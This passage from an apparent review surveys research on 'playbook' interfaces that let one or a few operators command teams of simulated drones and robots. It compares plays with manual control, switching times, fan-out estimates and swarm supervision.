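The Task Manager was part of a later study with 24 participants, half of whom worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. Each teammate had their own vehicles. On a five-point scale, participants rated the tool an average of 4.46 for prioritising tasks, 4.42 for making the next steps clear and 4.04 for having intuitive icons. These ratings are opinions and do not show whether the tool made the teams more effective.

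Frost and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that the participants asked for three changes. They wanted to see important details, especially whether a task was complete, without opening another window. They wanted a clearer link between each task and the plays called to deal with it. They also wanted to see at a glance who was responsible for what.

The redesign puts a bar under each task icon, with a section for each sub-task that is shaded when the sub-task is finished. A task and all its plays now share a colour, and tasks appear in columns according to who has them. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested the new version. They also planned to explore letting one operator borrow another's vehicle for a set time or task, which the original single-operator playbook did not need to handle. Calhoun and Bartik (2021) also call for research on two-way communication between people and automation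 in more complex missions with several collaborators.

### Turning written plans into robot behaviour

In IMPACT, the operator gives orders and the vehicles carry them out. In a multi-agent playbook from 2023, people also carry out the plays. They wear augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what they see, and work with four-legged robots on exploration and reconnaissance.

The researchers wanted to start from methods already known to work, such as those in training and operating manuals. Someone writes a plan as hierarchical text, specifying which actions happen in sequence and which happen at the same time. The software then runs the plan as a behaviour tree, a set of branching rules for choosing the next action.

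A behaviour tree usually has two main kinds of branch. One runs steps in order and fails if any step fails. The other lists alternatives and tries them in turn until one succeeds. For a robot watching a building, the tree might begin by checking the battery and sending the robot home if the charge is low. Otherwise, the robot would walk to the north side of the building and point its camera at the door. If something blocked the view, the next branch could send the robot to the east side instead.

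The 2023 system implements its behaviour trees with finite state machines, which are programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states, such as walking or waiting, and move between them according to set rules. Behaviour trees are also common in robotics outside playbooks. Several teams in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots exploring underground spaces, used them, partly because a tree makes it easy to trace why a robot chose a particular task.

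As the team works, its members send each other messages about the status of their tasks. If a robot has to search a corridor before a person enters it, a message that the search is complete can trigger the person's step in the plan. The researchers expected this shared knowledge to help people and robots predict each other's behaviour and to improve trust. They had a working real-time implementation but had not yet demonstrated these benefits.

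The 2002 planner looks ahead, so it can detect before take-off that the last target is out of range. A behaviour tree generally checks each condition when it gets to that step. Unless somebody has added a forecast of battery use to the rules, the robot may be halfway down the corridor before the battery branch turns it round. But a tree can switch to a prepared alternative immediately, without replanning the whole mission.

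*HARMONIC* (2024) describes an architecture that combines behaviour trees with OntoAgent, a program that reasons about plans and goals. Robots using it can understand and produce ordinary language, and can explain the reasons for their own and others' actions. The researchers tried it on a search task with a simulated team of robots. If a person asked such a robot why it turned back, it could explain how that served the goal of the search, which is more useful than naming the branch of the behaviour tree that ran.

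### Where a call can stall or fail

Speech recognition adds a risk of misunderstanding. In the second experiment, the software got 34 per cent of the words participants said to IMPACT wrong, including words in phrases outside its grammar. If it misrecognises the location, it can send the right kind of aircraft to the wrong building. IMPACT reduces this risk by giving visual and audio feedback on the command and drawing the proposed route before anything moves. The operator still has to look at the route. The written feedback starts to fade after two seconds, though a chat window keeps a copy.

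The confirmation step can itself delay a play. Two operators in the second experiment called plays by voice, left the confirmation window open while they called other plays, and came back to it later. On average, these calls took 14.23 minutes to complete. The whole experiment had only three spoken calls, too few to estimate how often such delays would happen, but a play can sit unfinished for longer than the vanishing boat would stay in view. A reminder that a play is awaiting confirmation would be a simple remedy, and safer than letting the play start by itself.

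A good plan can also become infeasible after the operator approves it. Headwinds can use up fuel, or another play can take a vehicle that this one needs. IMPACT's alert about a late arrival covers one such case, but someone still has to decide whether to let the aircraft arrive late or send a closer one, which would leave a gap in that aircraft's patrol. The better the software explains what has gone wrong, the less the operator has to work out while eleven other vehicles are still moving.

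A lost radio link is harder to handle because the operator may be unable to correct anything. How much a vehicle can do on its own then depends on where the software runs. Miller and colleagues allowed for software on board the aircraft, elsewhere, or split between the two. If the planner is on the ground and event handling is on board, an aircraft that loses the link can keep following its current plan and make small adjustments. It cannot receive a new play, and the operator's map may show a position several minutes old.

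In teams that coordinate by messages, a robot that stops sending updates might be stuck, out of range or already finished, and its teammates cannot tell which. A person waiting for the robot to clear a corridor needs to know how long to wait and what to do after that. The play can specify both in advance, but only if its author anticipated the loss of contact.

The software company Stottler Henke is developing *SCOUT*, a system intended to keep teamwork going through such gaps. It combines plays with software for planning, scheduling and allocating resources in real time. The company built a first prototype for NASA and is developing the system further for the US Air Force. According to the company, SCOUT will allow small groups of uncrewed aircraft to adapt and work together when communication isn't possible, but its description includes no test results.

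Even if aircraft can adapt while out of contact, they cannot ask for approval. A sub-task that requires approval must wait until the link returns, unless the aircraft already has permission to proceed. Such permission might be acceptable for continuing to photograph a building but not for releasing a weapon. The people who write the play must therefore decide beforehand whether to grant it for each sub-task.

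## Do plays improve performance over manual control?

A task model, a planner and a set of approval rules take a lot of work to build, and the work is worthwhile only if people do better with plays than without them. The IMPACT trials don't show whether they do, because IMPACT differed from its baseline in too many ways. Other experiments provide better evidence because they compared plays with manual control of the same simulated vehicles. Plays helped people win a simple game. In a more detailed simulation, plays made some tasks faster or more accurate but did not clearly improve overall mission performance.

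In these experiments, "manual control" means that the operator clicks on a map to place waypoints and each vehicle steers itself from one to the next. In Miller's terms, this is already delegation, at a low level of the task hierarchy. The experiments therefore compare giving many small orders with giving a few large ones. They did not test either against the joystick control of 2002, which would presumably do worse than both.

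### Capture the flag

The first evidence came from three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulation game in which one person supervises up to eight robots and tries to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues reported the experiments in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005). Depending on the experiment, participants could send robots to waypoints, call plays, or do both. The plays were fairly simple. *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, a 2005 paper by Furukawa, one of the researchers, lists circle defence, circle offence and patrol border. A robot patrolling the border keeps moving and reacts by itself to events such as an attack.

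In one experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, which is the kind of sudden change that plays are meant for. The play-calling interface raised the mission success rate and made missions shorter.

Another experiment compared giving people plays alone, waypoints alone, or both. They performed best with both, although they reported a slightly higher workload. This is probably because a play is sometimes wrong or only nearly right for the situation. Furukawa writes that less flexible interfaces are vulnerable to poor automation and unexpected events. If the patrol border play leaves a gap, an operator who also has waypoints can move one robot into it, while an operator with only plays can't close it unless another play happens to do so.

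That result makes it a little misleading to treat plays and manual control as alternatives. The original playbook designs and IMPACT both kept detailed manual orders available, and the RoboFlag results support that decision. Removing manual control because the plays were good would remove part of what made people perform well.

### Why the advantage vanished with eight robots

The remaining RoboFlag experiment asked how much choice an operator should have. The researchers built eight interfaces that differed in two respects, which were how complex an order could be and how many robots could receive it at once. Orders came in three sizes:

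- a waypoint
- a play, such as patrol border
- a "super-play", which combined several plays for a group of robots and offered offence, defence or a mixture

Four of the interfaces were restricted. For example, one allowed only waypoints for one robot at a time, and another only super-plays for the whole team. The other four let the operator choose how many robots to command, and the most flexible also offered all three sizes of order.

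With four robots, people did better with the flexible interfaces, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that this benefit disappeared with eight. Furukawa reports the same result but elsewhere in the paper calls the benefit "somewhat reduced", so it may be safer not to treat it as exactly zero.

With eight robots to supervise, the freedom to choose among control methods no longer improved performance. This doesn't show that plays stopped working, because the comparison was between flexible and restricted interfaces, and two of the restricted ones offered only plays or super-plays. Participants' workload ratings support this reading. They found supervising eight robots more demanding than supervising four, and waypoint-only interfaces more demanding than those built around plays.

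Furukawa proposed that choosing had come to take too much time. With the most flexible interface, an operator has to choose between a waypoint, a play and a super-play, then decide which robots should get the order, and then give it. The more robots there are, the more decisions the operator has to make.

To check the idea, Furukawa simulated the operator. The model divided the job into three steps, which were recognising the state of the game, deciding what to do and giving the order. It estimated how heavily each step loaded resources such as vision and thought. Furukawa ran the model 1,000 times for each interface and team size, simulating 60 seconds each time. The simulated operator's workload rose with eight robots and was high for the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots. The human ratings had shown a similar pattern.

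This support is limited because Furukawa assumed from the start that more options mean longer decisions and that operators need to step in more often with eight robots. With those assumptions, the model was almost certain to predict that flexibility adds workload. It also underestimated workload for the interfaces that commanded the whole team at once, until Furukawa changed an assumption about how often operators would have to intervene. The explanation is coherent and roughly fits the ratings, but another explanation might fit them too.

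Another possible explanation is that the two sides always had equal numbers, so an operator who went from commanding four robots to eight also had twice as many opponents to follow. A person supervising eight robots against four opponents might still have benefited from the extra flexibility.

If Furukawa is right, though, the problem is fairly easy to fix. A designer could offer fewer choices as the team grows, or set sensible defaults that the operator can override, as IMPACT did for the choice of vehicle.

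Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), including Parasuraman, wrote in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* that the RoboFlag game had "partially validated" delegation on a relatively simple task. They wanted tests in tactically realistic scenarios before anyone used the idea to design battlefield systems. They noted that interface designers had often believed in an idea, tested it too little and discovered the problems later. Their two main concerns here were workload and the time people need to switch between tasks.

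### Two operators and a shared pool of aircraft

By then some researchers had begun testing plays on simulated aircraft. In 2009, Fern and Shively compared several levels of automation for supervising multiple uncrewed aircraft. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) report that plays improved mission performance and workload in that experiment and two later ones, compared with manual control or automation that handled a single aircraft. They discuss the three experiments together and give no figures, so this is only weak evidence in favour of plays.

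The 2018 NASA report describes a much fuller test. Six pairs of participants shared either three or five simulated aircraft, and only one partner could control a given aircraft at a time. A partner who needed another aircraft had to request it, and its current owner had to agree. One partner watched a building entrance in a dense city centre, and the other watched a stretch of suburban road.

During each eight-minute mission, 30 civilian vehicles and six to eight military ones came out of the building or onto the road. Participants had to mark the civilian vehicles and track the military ones. Two to four of the military vehicles suddenly acquired a gun, and participants had to attack these high-value targets. They also had to answer occasional questions in a chat window, such as how many aircraft they were controlling. They knew that attacks had the highest priority and chat the lowest.

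To attack a target, the participant had to keep one camera locked on it, confirm its identity with a second aircraft's camera, put the laser in standby, point the laser at the target, put the missile in standby and fire.

Each pair did the missions in three ways. Under manual control, participants set the waypoints and moved each camera themselves. A second version added three sensor tools:

- Line of Sight showed where every camera was looking and which aircraft could get a view of a chosen spot.
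- Maintain adjusted the zoom so that a camera kept covering the same patch of ground as the aircraft moved.
- Coupling made two or more cameras look at the same point.

The third version had three plays instead:

- Surveillance sent aircraft to circle near a place and pointed their cameras at it.
- Route Recon flew them around a road and swept the cameras along it.
- Prosecute Target locked the cameras on the chosen target and put the laser and a weapon in standby.

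Participants could pick the aircraft for a play or let the software pick from those they controlled. They still had to engage the laser and fire the missile themselves, so the play automated the preparation for an attack but not the decision to attack.

The main results were as follows.

| | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
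| Time to attack in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a chat message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Overall score, out of 1 | 0.616 | 0.475 | 0.662 |

Plays did better than manual control on most rows, but several of the differences are too small to mean much. The four-point advantage in attacking targets was not statistically significant, and with about three targets per mission it amounts to roughly one more successful attack every eight missions. (The report's discussion gives 56 per cent for plays, but that is the manual figure.) The difference in overall score was not significant either. Tracking accuracy averaged 59 per cent and did not depend on the type of control.

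Two differences were statistically reliable and large enough to matter. Participants with plays took about half as long to attack targets in the city, and marked about eight percentage points more of the civilian vehicles, or two to three more per mission.

### Were the plays responsible for the speed?

The most impressive result in the study is the cut in attack time from 65 seconds to 33, but the sensor tools, which involve no named plans, produced the same reduction. For the operator with the vanishing boat, who has a minute to act, a reduction that large could decide whether the aircraft gets there.

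Fern and colleagues explain that the difficult part of an attack in the city was getting a second camera onto a target surrounded by tall buildings and other traffic. Both the plays and the tools could send the second camera the location where the first was looking, so the participant didn't have to search for the target again. The road results fit this explanation. An attack there involved the same laser and missile steps, but the time did not differ significantly among the three versions. If the play had saved time mainly by setting up the weapon, it should have helped on the road too.

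So a designer who only wanted faster attacks in the city could have added a button that points two cameras at one spot. The plays were clearly more accurate than the tools, since participants with tools attacked only a third of their targets correctly. The tools' average time presumably covers only the attacks that took place and so leaves out the targets that people missed.

Surprisingly, tools designed to help people understand what the cameras were showing left them worse off than having no tools. Participants rated these tools about as easy to use as the plays and, on average, equally useful. Fern and colleagues think that inexperienced people could not tell when each tool would help. It is obvious when to use a play called Prosecute Target, but less obvious when to lock the size of a camera's footprint on the ground, and a person may lose the target while working that out. This supports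 Miller's case for organising automation around tasks that the operator already recognises, though more training might have closed the gap.

### Did plays free up attention?

None of the three plays marked civilian vehicles, so the improvement in marking must have been indirect. Fern and colleagues suggest that plays left operators with more attention for other tasks. A simpler possibility is that Surveillance and Route Recon kept the cameras pointed where vehicles appeared. Either would be a benefit, but only the first would mean that operators had capacity for something else, such as controlling more aircraft.

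The other evidence on attention is mixed. Workload ratings were around the middle of the scale in every condition and did not differ significantly. Participants with plays answered chat messages faster than manual operators but answered fewer of them. Each mission had only six messages, so the manual operators' advantage was less than one extra answer. Still, it goes against the idea that plays left people with spare attention.

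Fern and colleagues suspect that people with plays or tools became absorbed in the camera pictures, which they call tunnelling, whereas manual control forced people to keep looking around the whole screen, including the chat window. They think tunnelling might fade with practice. It could be a serious problem in jobs like that of IMPACT's operators, who received their tasks by chat and could handle each play perfectly but miss the commander's next message.

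The overall score does not fully capture any of this. Participants earned 50 points for a correct attack, 20 for tracking a military vehicle, 10 for a chat answer and 5 for marking a civilian vehicle. They lost points for mistakes, up to 100 for attacking the wrong vehicle. Speed earned no points, so an attack that took 65 seconds scored the same as one that took 33. The score therefore left out the largest effect of plays. Fern and colleagues point out that counting speed would have favoured plays.

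How much the time saved should count depends on the mission. Saving half a minute may matter more than correctly marking several civilian vehicles if the target will drive away. If the target will stay put for an hour, the time saved matters very little, and the scoring was about right.

Having five aircraft instead of three raised the average score from 0.552 to 0.617. This difference was significant and slightly larger than the one between plays and manual control. The researchers found no sign that plays helped more with five aircraft than with three. But two people sharing five aircraft have only two or three each, far fewer than the eight robots at which RoboFlag's flexible interfaces lost their advantage.

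### When one order replaces four

An experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point tested whether a single order to a group works better than separate orders to its members, which is one part of the playbook idea, though it did not test a playbook. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues presented the results in 2025 in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*. The 22 participants, aged 19 to 77, included cadets, more senior Army personnel and civilians. Each moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines to radio for permission to continue.

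In one condition, participants placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, twelve in all. In the other, they placed one per line, and the robots kept the formation themselves. The second method was no quicker, although it needed fewer waypoints. It took 4.32 minutes on average, compared with 4.05 for the first, and the researchers regarded the times as very similar. Ratings of mental effort and usability were also similar.

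The group order did improve the formation, which scored a perfect 12 compared with an average of 9.45 when participants placed each waypoint. This was almost guaranteed, because the software held the formation by itself. Participants also answered about 93 per cent of questions about the situation correctly when using group orders, compared with about 88 per cent when directing robots individually. Automation seems to have helped them keep track of the situation here, perhaps because they had less to do while the robots were moving.

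The two conditions also differed in more than the number of waypoints. They used different software, and with the group order participants planned before the robots set off. The route was a straight line over flat ground, and clicking twelve times instead of three is a small part of a four-minute mission that includes three radio calls. Aldridge and colleagues chose an easy task as a baseline for harder ones. Their result illustrates that automating orders saves little time when giving them is not what slows the mission down.

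### How far do these results extend?

The NASA experiment had twelve participants in only six teams. Partners shared aircraft and affected each other's results, so the participants were not twelve independent tests of the system. As Fern and colleagues describe it, the statistical analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not between pairs, which makes the borderline results less secure than they look. With so few teams, the lack of a clear difference in overall score is also not evidence that plays and manual control are equally good. The gap was 0.046, and each score had a standard error of 0.036. A larger study could plausibly find that plays have a useful advantage, or none.

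The participants were also unusual. All were men with no military, piloting or drone experience, and the researchers required them to play video games for at least ten hours a week. This could have biased the comparison in either direction. People who game that much are probably better than most at handling several camera views with a hand controller, which would make manual control look good. But experienced operators might set up a laser and missile by hand much faster, so a play would save them less time. They might also have known what to do with the sensor tools.

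The choice of plays matters more than either of these. Participants had to watch a building, watch a road and attack targets, and they had one play for each task. This is a fair test of how much a well-chosen play helps, but it does not show how often operators on a real mission would have one. Fern and colleagues say that the benefit in their experiment depended directly on how well the plays suited the tasks. They expect plays to be most useful where similar tasks come up regularly, and less certain to help where tasks change often and the set of plays is small.

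A harder test would include events that interfere with the plays. Freedy and colleagues planned one in which a person would direct two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to clear a road of bombs before a convoy arrived. They intended to block the road, cut off communications and make vehicles break down, so participants would have to revise their plans. Their 2007 paper describes the design but has no results.

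None of the comparisons counted the work of writing the plays. Aldridge and colleagues report that turning a sketched military plan into instructions for robots still takes expert programmers minutes to hours. A play that took four hours to write and saved 30 seconds per use would have to be used 480 times to make up for the time spent writing it. Writing it may still be worthwhile, because people usually have more time to spare before a mission than during one, but the case is stronger for tasks they expect to repeat.

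## How quickly can a person change from one play to another?

Choosing a pre-written play still takes time, and operators often have to choose because the situation has just changed. Freedy and colleagues named the time people need to switch between tasks as one of their main concerns about delegation. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman measured switching time in a small experiment (*Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, 2006). People who had only plays took more than twice as long to switch between attack and defence as people who directed each robot by hand.

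### Changing from attack to defence

Twelve participants played the RoboFlag capture-the-flag game with four, six or eight robots. The experiment compared five interfaces, including one with manual control only, one with plays only and one with both.

People are generally slower to start a different task than to repeat the last one, and the difference is called a switch cost. Squire and colleagues measured it by comparing orders of a different kind from the last with orders of the same kind. Participants averaged 2.32 seconds for a switch and 0.97 seconds for a repeat, a switch cost of 1.35 seconds.

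Changes between attack and defence took longer than the average switch. They took 2.47 seconds with manual control, 6.55 seconds with plays only and 4.40 seconds with both. A better menu would not have saved much time, because moving the mouse took only about 0.6 seconds and most of the time was presumably spent deciding.

Squire and colleagues attribute the difference to a play having more consequences to consider. A person who sends one robot to a waypoint can correct the order a moment later, but calling a defensive play commits several robots to a pattern of behaviour, so the person has to think about what they will all do and stop doing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. People who give many small orders also get more practice at giving orders, which could account for part of the difference.

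Missions also took longer with plays only than with manual control only, but in the 2005 RoboFlag tests a play-calling interface shortened missions against an unpredictable opponent. The samples were too small to safely generalize from either result. In both sets of experiments, plays worked better when people could also give manual orders. Squire and colleagues' participants switched about two seconds faster with both than with plays only, perhaps because they could fix a small problem by hand without reconsidering the whole team's plan.

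In a later capture-the-flag experiment with four or eight robots, people again took longer to switch between tasks when the robots were more highly automated. The number of robots did not affect the switching delay. This is some evidence against Furukawa's idea that choosing takes too long with eight robots, although a larger team could still need more orders even if each one took no longer. The result favors plays, because the same delay spread over eight robots is less time per robot than over four.

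### When is one play quicker than several orders?

A play can take longer to call than a single manual order and still save time if it replaces enough orders. This rough illustration uses Squire and colleagues' figures but is not one of their results. Suppose the first manual order takes 2.47 seconds, each further order takes 1.87 seconds, and calling a play takes 6.55 seconds. The last column shows the result if each further order takes 0.97 seconds, the average for a repeat in the experiment.

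| Manual orders the play replaces | Total time if further orders take 1.87 s | Total time if further orders take 0.97 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 s | 2.47 s |
| 2 | 4.34 s | 3.44 s |
| 3 | 6.21 s | 4.41 s |
| 4 | 8.08 s | 5.38 s |
| 5 | 9.95 s | 6.35 s |
| 6 | 11.82 s | 7.32 s |

The play saves time only when it replaces at least four orders on the first assumption, or at least six on the second. With an interface that offers both methods, where the switch took 4.40 seconds, replacing three orders is enough on either assumption, though on the second the play then saves only 0.01 seconds.

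The operator looking for the boat has four aircraft and four jobs to assign, so a play would save about a second and a half on the first assumption. If each job is different enough to count as a switch, the four manual orders take 9.88 seconds and the play saves 3.3 seconds. Either saving is small when the boat will be in view for a minute. A few extra seconds of deciding also hardly matter compared with the 30 or so that Fern and colleagues' participants saved on each attack in the city. The work a play saves after the call is usually more important, because an aircraft flying to a single waypoint would already need its next order by then.

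### How many vehicles can one person handle?

Researchers estimate this with a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, defined it as the time a robot stays usefully active after an order, divided by the time the person spends interacting with it. A closely related version, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, took as their starting point, is:

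**Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to restore its performance. If an aircraft can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others like it during those 60 seconds, for a total of seven aircraft.

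Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: noticing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next and giving the order. They found that giving the order is a minor part of the total when there are several robots. Squire and colleagues' figure of 0.6 seconds for mouse movement fits this finding well. Switching takes extra time mainly because the person has to recall what the robot was doing and work out what it should do next, and both steps are hard to observe. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse activity which aircraft a person was dealing with, but not when the person had finished reorienting and begun to solve the problem.

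The formula also assumes that a vehicle gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time:

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

A vehicle may wait because the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. An average wait of 10 seconds would reduce the number of aircraft in the example from seven to four.

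A good play raises neglect time by giving a vehicle more to do before it needs another order, but it may also raise interaction time because the person may take longer to choose it. The invented figures below illustrate how these two effects can combine.

| Type of order | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out with no waiting | Fan-out with 10 s of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 60 s | 10 s | 7 | 4 |
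| Play that adds little | 75 s | 15 s | 6 | 4 |
| Play that adds a lot | 120 s | 15 s | 9 | 5.8 |

When no vehicle has to wait for the operator, a play for a single vehicle raises fan-out only if it increases neglect time by a larger proportion than interaction time. The last column also slightly overstates fan-out with plays because it keeps waiting time fixed. If the operator spends 15 seconds on one aircraft instead of 10, any aircraft behind it in the queue waits longer.

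### Most of the waiting comes from not noticing

Cummings and Mitchell tested the revised formula with 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking targets on a schedule, in a quieter and a busier half-hour session. The participants used one of four kinds of software support, with three people for each kind:

- a table of times and expected actions
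- the same information drawn as a timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and recommendations for avoiding them
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Including the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft by 36 per cent with the most automated support and by up to 67 per cent with the other versions. Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one, happened because operators had not noticed that an aircraft needed them. For example, an operator might forget to fire on a target and leave the aircraft circling.

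The people who got recommendations had the most trouble. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of their four aircraft and could not control them effectively. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that the most automated version did best on several measures but led to aircraft destroying friendly targets by mistake more often.

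The experiment had only three people per condition, far too few to estimate a percentage reliably, and it did not use plays. But it suggests that a faster way to call a play would solve only part of the problem, because an operator who has not noticed the boat won't call one.

More recent work finds that people also misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone. Olsen and Wood had already seen this when they tried to measure neglect time directly. Their users often stepped in before a robot was in trouble, because they saw an obstacle ahead or did not trust the robot to get round it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work unaided from how long the person believes it can. The robot's real ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate gets worse. In their experiment,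 the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people could manage.

An operator gains little from a play that can run unattended for two minutes if they check on it every 20 seconds. If Miller is right that familiar plays help people judge a machine's reliability, such plays may also raise fan-out.

No single fan-out figure holds for every mission, and the number of vehicles can change during one. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. When the number of drones rose by two or four from one clip to the next, people tended to report no more workload than when the number stayed the same. When it fell by the same amount, workload tended to stay high. Hunt and colleagues had expected larger changes to shift workload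 further, but with larger changes the differences disappeared, which they attribute to a mental reset. They acknowledge that watching for a missing drone is much simpler than running a mission. Still, an operator whose play has just released two aircraft may not feel the drop in workload immediately.

### One robot at a time, or a group at once

The fan-out formula describes an operator who goes from robot to robot, giving each one instructions and then leaving it alone. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, call this sequencing and contrast it with playbook-style management, in which the person directs groups of robots through high-level orders and the robots coordinate among themselves. Their four experiments involved 80 people and mostly simulated robots. They did not compare the two styles directly, but they show when each runs into difficulty.

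The first study, with 16 people, supports the finding about noticing. Participants guided a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems, either steering it directly or setting a series of waypoints. The robot sometimes got stuck. With waypoints and no alert, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stuck robot than with direct steering. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. More automation had let people turn to other work, as intended, but they then needed an alert to draw their attention back to the robot.

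In the second, 23 people each guided three robots to a series of goals. Goodrich and colleagues had measured how a robot's performance declined when a person left it alone, and used this to predict each team's performance. In the most complicated mazes, teams with two or three closely steered robots did better than predicted. Operators could not leave these robots alone long enough to attend to all of them, so they stopped trying. They spread the robots across the maze, guided whichever one was near a goal and ignored goals that were far away. Goodrich and colleagues call this a "zone defense".

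The software had no play of that name. People invented a group plan because going from robot to robot had become too much work, and the plan helped. This is some of the best evidence that overloaded operators naturally think in plays. It also shows a weakness in fan-out as a prediction, since people change their method when they reach the limit the formula describes.

The third experiment tested what a team order has to include. Eleven people used three robots to chase three opponents through a maze, and two robots had to be close to an opponent to catch it. At random moments the participants had to play Tetris and could neither see nor direct the robots. Some versions of the software let them send the whole team somewhere with one order. In one version, the robots stopped and waited when they arrived. Very few people used that order, and those who did had poor results while they were playing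 Tetris. In another version, each robot chose something useful to do when it arrived, such as searching or following an opponent, and more people used the order.

The robots in that version also found opponents much more often during Tetris than they did in a similar version without team orders, but less often while the person was attending to them. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that people spent more of their attention on planning, and that the plans then kept working without further attention. This matches Squire and colleagues' finding that choosing a group order takes time. Whether that time is well spent depends on whether the operator will soon have to attend to something else. With eleven people and five mixtures of automation, the study allows only general conclusions, and Goodrich and colleagues warn that team-level automation may not always improve performance.

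The last experiment may help speed up the choice itself. Thirty people planned a mission in which three robots had to cross dangerous ground and reach three places, either at the same time or one after another. Each person used four interfaces. One was a map where the person adjusted one robot's path and the software changed the other paths to keep the timing right. Instead of paths, the other three showed the possible arrival times, the risk to each robot, or a graph of both.

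The map was the hardest to use, and people chose plans with it that exposed the robots to significantly more danger. It was quicker when some areas were off limits, but otherwise the interfaces did not differ significantly in speed. Displaying the consequences of a play made the work easier and the choices better, but not generally faster. Such a display seems a sensible remedy if people are slow to change plays because they have to imagine the consequences. Goodrich and colleagues recommend letting the operator adjust the timing and risk of a play, but not always each robot's movements.

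Operators can combine control styles. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, suggest starting with a play and then giving a single robot a new task when circumstances require it. Some jobs give operators less choice. For example, two robots pushing a box together cannot take turns waiting for instructions, so each robot's neglect time depends on what the other is doing and the usual fan-out formula does not apply.

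### Plays for a hundred robots

As the number of robots grows, a person eventually has to give orders to groups instead of to each robot. By the simple formula, a person who gives each of 100 robots five seconds of attention needs every robot to work alone for more than eight minutes at a time. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the newer fan-out model to group orders, which the older models could not handle. In Perkins's three experiments, group orders let a person manage more robots but made it harder to see what any one robot was doing and to redirect it.

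The DARPA swarm programme mentioned earlier tried this outdoors. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes its final exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town on a US Army base. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed a swarm of ground robots and small aircraft. The team wrote a plan in several phases before each mission, and the commander started each phase when conditions were right. The commander could also order single tactics, such as surveying a building. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

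The interface offered three ways to order a tactic, so the commander could trade control for speed with each order. Choosing the tactic and each vehicle gave the most control but took the most time. Pointing at a building or vehicle opened a form with some details already filled in. For the simplest orders, the commander could point at a building to start a survey immediately, and the software picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Adams and colleagues do not report how many seconds each method took.

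Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from body sensors and other measurements. It classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour of the 17 hours measured. The software's models came from an earlier laboratory task, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Only two people served as commander. Both had helped to develop the system and normally used it for three to eight hours a week. They completed their missions, so one well-practised person can direct a swarm of this size. A newcomer who has to stop and think about what each tactic will do might only manage a much smaller one.

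## What happens when no play fits the situation?

Operators get quicker at calling plays with practice, but missions produce some situations that no play covers. Fern and colleagues expected a small set of plays to help less when tasks change often. A more serious worry is that operators who rely on plays might handle a surprise worse than operators who never had any.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose an operator finds a boat sinking, with people in the water, but every play covers searching for boats or following them. If the operator looks for a suitable play and finds none, they at least know straight away that the team has to do the work some other way. The team then depends on the operator's ability to improvise. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed improvisation as something people did better than the machines of the day, and Shively (2015) still recommended building on that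 list in *Human Autonomy Integration*, a set of NASA slides.

A play can also fit only part of a situation. The boat might run into a harbour where one of the four aircraft is not allowed to fly. The play for following a boat would still do most of what the operator wants, so the operator may be tempted to call it. The lost coverage may not matter until the boat leaves through the gap that the fourth aircraft would have covered.

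Sometimes a suitable play exists but the system runs a different one. The operator may have misread the situation, or the speech software may have misrecognized the play's name. Writing more plays would not prevent this and might make it more common, because a longer list has more plays that resemble each other.

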